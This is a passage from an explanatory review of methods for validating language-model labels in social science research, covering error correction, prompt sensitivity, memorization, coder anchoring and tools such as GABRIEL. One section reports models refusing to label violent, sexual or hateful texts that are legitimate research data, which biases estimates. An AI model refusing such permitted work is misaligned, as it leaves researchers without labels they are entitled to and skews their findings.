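Like Bisbee and Spirling's correction, these methods all count every disagreement as an error by the model. Suppose 10 of the 36 false positives in the example were texts where the model correctly labeled implicit moral rhetoric that the coders missed. The estimate should then be 21.6% instead of 19.6%, but the formula removes the model's correct labels along with its wrong ones. Hand-coding more texts would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

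Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, deal with the problem by adding another layer of checking. Two ordinary coders label a random sample, and an expert decides on a random part of that sample. The expert's labels correct the coders' labels, which in turn correct the model's:

corrected label = prediction from the model + correction from the coders + correction from the expert.

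As before, the method divides each correction by the probability that the text was selected for expert review. The expert can focus on texts where the two coders disagreed but must also review some where they agreed, since both coders may have made the same mistake.

Chew and Williams tested this on simulated data and on Wikipedia discussion comments labelled by crowd workers. The confidence intervals contained the true value as often as they should. When the coders' labels contained useful information, the typical error was 10 to 17% lower than with a correction based on the expert's labels alone, about the same improvement as adding 23 to 45% more expert labels. The method still estimates what the expert would decide, so any errors the experts share would remain in the results.

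The extra layer doesn't help if no expert could determine the correct label. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) points out that a text may lack the information a definition requires, in which case there is no true label. Nakamura and colleagues raise the same objection about ambiguous texts, which is why they report a range. The problem may especially affect confidence-driven inference, because people often disagree about the same texts that make a model unsure.

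### Correcting without human labels

Some researchers hope to avoid hand-coding altogether. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) instead uses several imperfect measurements of each text. *Counting Under Disagreement* describes a method of this kind by Egami and Shin (2026), which estimates the error rates of three or more models from their labels alone. The method assumes that, among texts with the same true label and features, the models' errors are independent of one another.

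In the earlier arithmetic, two coders who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of texts. Reversing the calculation gives the accuracy of equally good models from how often they agree, provided that their errors are independent and they do better than chance. But if the models agree 90% of the time because they share many of their mistakes, the calculation gives an accuracy of about 95%, even though they may still be right only 80% of the time.

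Ludwig and colleagues consider independence hard to defend, because different models are trained on much of the same text and different prompts go to the same model. Conditioning on features of the text could remove some of this dependence, but the researcher would need to know which features matter. The most direct way to find out is to have people code some of the texts.

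## What should be checked and reported before machine labels are used?

Researchers already publish findings that rest on a model's labels, often with little evidence that the labels are good. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched 2,143 papers published in eight leading social science journals between 2022 and September 2025. They found 27 in which researchers had prompted a language model to measure a social concept. Those papers included 50 measurement tasks. The model coded data in 47 of them and stood in for survey respondents in the other three.

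In 29 of the 50 tasks, the researchers only named the concept in a word or short phrase and never defined it. Rathje and colleagues, for example, asked GPT whether a post was "offensive" without explaining what should count. Only four tasks had prompts with detailed rules on what to include and exclude. For eight tasks, the papers reported no validation. For nearly all the others, researchers compared the model's labels with reference labels and usually offered no other evidence.

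The reference labels were sometimes weak too. For six tasks, the papers didn't report how well the human coders agreed. For eight, the reference labels came from off-the-shelf software such as LIWC, a word-counting program, and for six of those nobody had checked whether the software worked for the task. One study of 68,000 posts compared the model's labels with human labels for 50 of them.

These papers are the first in their journals to use the method, so practice may have improved since. The exact counts are also slightly uncertain because Desai and an assistant each coded about half of the papers instead of both coding all of them. But the gaps are too large for a few miscoded papers to explain.

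### A fixed definition and fresh texts

The researcher first needs a written definition, because without one nobody can say whether a label is wrong. Desai and colleagues want the definition mainly for this purpose. They don't insist that all of it go into the prompt, since long definitions sometimes make a model's labels worse.

The texts used to improve the prompt should be separate from the texts used to test it. If 20 prompts would each label 80% of a large collection correctly, their scores on a test of 100 texts will typically miss 80% by about 4 points through luck. If the prompts' mistakes are independent, the best of the 20 will score between 87 and 88% on average, and a researcher who picks that prompt and reports its score will overstate its accuracy by about 7 points. Real prompts tend to fail on the same texts, so the overstatement is usually smaller. Testing the chosen prompt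 once on new texts removes this bias. Any worked examples in the prompt must come from the texts used to improve it.

*Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), a study of software engineering research, followed a careful sequence. Its researchers settled the codebook's definitions and boundary rules before a model labelled the papers. Two people then coded 100 papers without seeing the model's labels or each other's. The researchers excluded twelve papers, eight because they weren't about AI and four because one coder had left a label incomplete. On the remaining 88, the model and the coders agreed on 67 to 82% of labels for the engineering problem a paper addressed.

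The study reports the agreement for each pair separately and doesn't create a consensus label afterwards, so readers can see how much the result depends on the coder. But with 88 papers, an agreement of 82% has a margin of error of about 8 points.

### Enough examples of the rarest category

For rare constructs, the total number of hand-coded texts says little about how good the test is. Recall depends only on the texts that are truly positive, and a random sample may contain hardly any. The table shows how many to expect, and how precisely they measure a recall of 0.80, using the usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval:

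| True share of positive texts | Positives in 50 texts | Positives in 400 texts | Margin for recall with 400 texts | Texts needed for a margin of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 80 | ±9 points | 310 |
| 5% | 2 or 3 | 20 | ±18 points | 1,230 |
| 2% | 1 | 8 | ±28 points | 3,070 |

When 5% of texts are positive, a sample of 50 is nearly useless for estimating recall, the share of positives that the model finds. If the sample contains three positives, a model that misses half of all positives still has a one in eight chance of finding all three. A sample of 400 would contain about 20 positives, enough to tell a recall of 0.80 from one of 0.50, but not from one of 0.70.

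Hand-coding more of the texts that the model labelled "yes" improves the estimate of precision, the share of those labels that are correct, but it is not enough to estimate recall, the share of positive texts that the model finds. Suppose 500 of 10,000 texts are positive, and the model labels 875 texts "yes", 400 of them correctly. By hand-coding 200 of those 875, the researcher can estimate precision to within about 7 percentage points. But the 100 positive texts that the model missed are scattered among 9,125 "no" labels, and a sample of 200 of those will contain about two misses. Estimating recall therefore takes much more hand-coding, and a paper that reports only precision may have skipped that work.

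### Prompts, runs and versions

Testing a model with one prompt doesn't show how it would have performed with slightly different wording. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 versions of a prompt asking a model to sort 500 questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a number, a place or a person. Depending on the version, accuracy ranged from 55% to 81% for GPT-4o mini and from 39% to 76% for Llama 3.1 8B. Liu ran both models at their least random setting, so the differences came from the wording.

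Both are small models from 2024, and the prompts that Liu quotes list the categories without defining them. The labels may well vary less with a stronger model and a proper codebook. In the same study, labels for the truth of political statements varied much less. Liu attributes this to the models' factual knowledge, but the measure gives partial credit when two prompts produce neighbouring levels of truth, which may explain some of the stability.

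Taking the majority label across ten prompts raised accuracy by about 9% and made the results far more consistent, but it cost ten times as much. Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the prompts produce, so it only helps when the labels vary from prompt to prompt.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends varying the prompt and the model, and also running the same prompt more than once. In its demonstrations on simple business texts, small design choices changed results by 12 to 85 percentage points. It makes sense to calculate the final estimate separately from each set of labels, because readers care about that estimate. If three reasonable prompts gave differences between two parties of 1, 7 and 12 points, reporting only the 7 would mislead, whereas with differences of 6, 7 and 8 the choice of prompt would hardly matter.

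Model versions are harder to control. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that companies may change hosted models silently, and that an old model can be hard to recover even if the researcher recorded its name. When Bermejo and colleagues reran GPT-3.5 after an update, its scores on three tasks fell. Researchers can limit the effects of such changes by labelling the whole collection with one dated version and saving the raw output. If the version changes partway through, they should run the test texts again. If the model is open, they can also keep a copy of it.

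### Texts the model has already seen

Labels that a model memorized in training inflate its test score. If a model has memorized the labels for half of a public archive and gets 80% of the rest right, it will score 90% on the archive but 80% on new material.

What a model already knows about a text can also distort its labels, even when the labels themselves are new. Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026), in *GPT as a Measurement Tool*, give the example of rating the optimism of a company's 2008 report. The model might infer pessimism from the year, or from what it knows about the company's later share price, and pay little attention to what the managers wrote.

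Fresh hand-coding solves the first problem, because labels that nobody has published can't be in the training data. For the second, researchers can compare texts from before and after the model's training cut-off, the date of its most recent training data. They can also remove names and dates from a sample and see whether the labels change. Desai and colleagues also mention a study by Di Leo and colleagues (2025) that searched for its validation data in Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. Finding the data there is a clear warning, but not finding it proves less, because companies also train on material that outsiders can't search.

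### Refusals and the written record

Models sometimes refuse to label a text, especially if it is violent, sexual or hateful, and those may be the texts a study is about. Suppose 200 of 1,000 posts are hateful, and the model refuses to label 50 of the hateful posts and 10 of the others. If the researcher drops the refused posts and all the remaining labels are right, the estimated share of hateful posts is 16% instead of 20%. The bias could differ between groups if one group's posts trigger more refusals.

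The papers that Desai and colleagues reviewed handled refusals in different ways. Rathje and colleagues discarded posts that triggered a content filter. Another team kept asking the model until it produced a number, which may force a label onto a text that gives no basis for one. A third team showed that leaving out the refusals didn't change its results, which is a useful check, but the result holds only for that study. It is safer to report the number of refusals in each group and have people code the refused texts.

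Only six of the 50 tasks were reported with an explanation of how the researchers turned the model's answers into labels. Many papers also left out the exact prompt, the model version or the settings. Desai and colleagues want journals to require all of these, along with a definition of the construct and a description of the validation, much as journals expect survey researchers to publish their questions and sampling procedures.

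### Dividing the work between people and models

Researchers can code some items by hand and leave the rest to a model. An early proposal for dividing the work this way came from software engineering. In *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024) compared six models with human raters on ten tasks. Agreement among the models strongly predicted their agreement with people, so Ahmed and colleagues suggest using agreement among models to decide whether a task suits them. For suitable tasks, they use the model's confidence to decide which items it can code in place of a person.

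In one task, three people rated each item, judging whether two summaries of a piece of code were similar. Giving the model half of one rater's work, chosen by confidence, didn't significantly change the raters' agreement. This was a cautious step, since the model supplied only about a sixth of the ratings.

Sending disputed texts to people can remove many errors with relatively little reading. Suppose several models label 10,000 texts and disagree on 1,500 of them. If the majority label is wrong for 35% of the disputed texts and 5% of the others, there are 525 errors in the first group and 425 in the second. Careful coders could remove more than half of the errors by reading only the disputed texts, which are 15% of the collection. The other 425 errors are in texts on which the models agree, and only checking a random sample of those texts would reveal them.

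People can spend time on the codebook as well as on the texts. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), a model drafts new instructions for categories on which the models disagree, and experts with limited time review the drafts for the categories that seem to need review most.

A project can also divide the work by category. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) tested five model systems and three people on a 72-item codebook for messages written by school educators. An expert who did not know whether a person or a model had done the coding favoured the human version 51.5% of the time, which is indistinguishable from an even split. The results for individual codes were much less even. Six codes were suitable for automation (two of them with light review), 16 were suitable for a system in which people check the labels the model is unsure about, and 15 needed human expertise. On some codes,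 the human coders agreed with one another but the expert preferred the model's reading, so assigning those codes by agreement alone would have given them to the wrong coder.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* advises against relying on a model's labels in some cases, including decisions about individuals, such as hiring or diagnosis, and constructs on which experts disagree for substantive reasons. In these cases, it allows the model only an advisory role under close human supervision.

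### Coders who see the model's label

Many projects have a person approve or correct labels suggested by a model, but people tend to accept the suggestions, which weakens the check. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 crowd workers. Most of the work concerned 200 quotations from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, which the workers coded for themes such as mistrust or the influence of family. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw labels from GPT-4 (a version from late 2023) or Llama 3.1 70B.

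Without suggestions, the majority of workers chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 assigned. When they saw its suggestions, this rose to 81–87%, depending on how the screen presented them. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the increase. With suggestions, workers felt more confident but were no faster.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels. Its average F1 was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The model was the same in both cases, so a researcher who used the assisted labels as the reference would have reported a much higher score because GPT-4's suggestions had influenced the people labeling the text. The suggestions also inflated agreement among the workers. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose rose from 8% to 38% when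 those labels were already highlighted on the screen.

The suggestions also changed the substantive result. Without them, the crowd workers found four quotations in which people said they had based their decision on data. With them, the workers found 19, which moved this motive from the least common of three to a tie for second. Some of the extra labels may be right, because untrained workers choosing among 20 labels will overlook things, but the study had no expert standard to check them against. Trained coders may also resist suggestions better than crowd workers do.

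In *Bias in the Loop*, a later experiment using a task with known answers, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and planted errors. People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but 31% of those they could recognize only by understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. This is worrying for coding constructs, where most mistakes are of the second kind.

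Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer wrong suggestions than the other half, but also fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference. Among the participants who had earlier answered a survey about AI, those who were sceptical of it missed fewer errors than those who liked it.

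Beck and colleagues studied a factual task, so the effects may differ in size when people code moral rhetoric or loneliness. Both experiments still support having people code the validation sample before they see any of the model's labels. Showing coders the model's suggestions is less risky in the rest of the project if the researcher has such a sample to measure how the suggestions change the labels.

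### Help with finding the evidence

The Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organization, has tried a more limited use of AI. Every year, five trained coders spend about four months answering more than 30 questions about restrictions on religion in each of 198 countries and territories. They search constitutions and reports by governments, the United Nations and human rights groups for relevant laws and events, then decide how to classify each case. Two coders review every case independently. Majumdar and Bestvater (2026) explain in *Can AI Research Tools Help Code Data About Restrictions on Religion?* that the search takes up most of the time, so Pew tested whether AI could help with it while people still decided how to classify each case.

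In the first trial, from December 2024 to February 2025, the team loaded its usual sources for 2021 into Google's NotebookLM, a tool that answers questions about uploaded documents and cites the passages it used. The team asked it every codebook question for Germany, Iceland, Jamaica, Nigeria and Singapore, and a selection of the questions for eight more countries. In the second trial, in July and August 2025, the team used Nexis+ AI to search a database of news articles for evidence beyond the usual sources. This trial covered eight countries and part of the codebook. The team compared both sets of results with its earlier hand-coded data, and coders checked every citation.

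Pew needed both checks because verifying citations exposes false or irrelevant evidence, but only the comparison with earlier coding can reveal what a tool left out. Omissions are the greater danger here, since a coder can't classify an incident missing from the summary. If a tool overlooked more incidents in countries with little press coverage, those countries would look freer than they are, even though people had made every coding decision.

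A test can also go out of date quickly. By the time Majumdar and Bestvater described the trials in November 2026, both companies had updated and renamed their products.

### OpenAI's GABRIEL toolkit

GABRIEL is a free software package from OpenAI that asks a GPT model the same question about every text in a collection and returns a category or a score from 0 to 100. OpenAI calls GPT "highly accurate" at labelling in its announcement of the package, *Scaling social science research*, and leaves researchers to validate their own results. The evidence for that accuracy comes from Asirvatham and colleagues, whose work OpenAI funded. Two of the three researchers worked at OpenAI during the project.

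Their largest test covers more than 1,000 yes/no tasks from over 300 public data sets. The best models had a median accuracy of 85%, and accuracy on the middle half of the tasks ranged from about 70% to 95%. This is strong evidence that GPT can code a wide range of material without special preparation. But on the task at the 10th percentile, accuracy was only around 50% or a little more, which is close to chance. Poor human labels may explain some of the low scores. A researcher with a new construct still can't know how well GPT will code it without testing it.

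Asirvatham and colleagues also conclude that GPT is generally indistinguishable from a human rater. They base this on how closely GPT-5 and individual people matched the average human rating on 23 variables. GPT-5 did better on 13, worse on three and about equally well on seven. However, 21 of the variables are expert ratings of political conditions, such as press freedom, in a given country and year. For these, the model received no text to code and had to rely on what it had learned about the country in training. Only the other two involved reading a text, and GPT-5 did better than people on politeness and slightly worse on formality.

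Asirvatham and colleagues report results on prompts that look very different from Liu's. They rewrote their standard prompt in 100 styles, including mock-archaic English and internet slang, and rated 300 passages from State of the Union addresses with each. Average correlations with the standard prompt's ratings ranged from 0.76 for isolationism to 0.98 for a focus on foreign policy. Rewording the definitions lowered the correlations somewhat more, to only 0.64 for anger towards the other party. The ranking of passages is therefore fairly stable, but correlations don't measure whether the ratings as a whole move up or down.

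In another experiment on whether models follow definitions, GPT gave invented tweets praising plants and landscapes an average of about 50 out of 100 for being "pro environment" when the term had no definition. With a definition that covered only clean energy, their average fell to 5, while tweets about clean energy scored 93. GPT followed the definition much better than the small open models did with swapped category names, but its task was also easier because the invented tweets stuck closely to their assigned subjects.

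To check for memorization, Asirvatham and colleagues compared accuracy on data sets that appeared online before and after each model's training cut-off, and found no significant difference. Memorization is therefore unlikely to explain the high average accuracy, but a model could still have memorized a particular well-known archive. The researchers also tested for shortcuts by removing the relevant content from a text and having the model rate the rest. In invented speeches by Labour politicians, the environmental rating fell by 98% once the environmental passages were removed, so the model wasn't simply inferring it from left-wing views. In real reports on local business regulation, the rating fell by 81%. The remainder could come from a shortcut or from traces of environmental content that the removal missed.

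Researchers can use this last test for their own constructs, and machine labels are cheap enough to leave money for the other checks. Asirvatham and colleagues estimate that rating 100,000 sermons on ten attributes would cost about $1,083 with GPT-5 and $700,000 with human coders. At that rate, having human coders rate a validation sample of 400 sermons would cost about $2,800.
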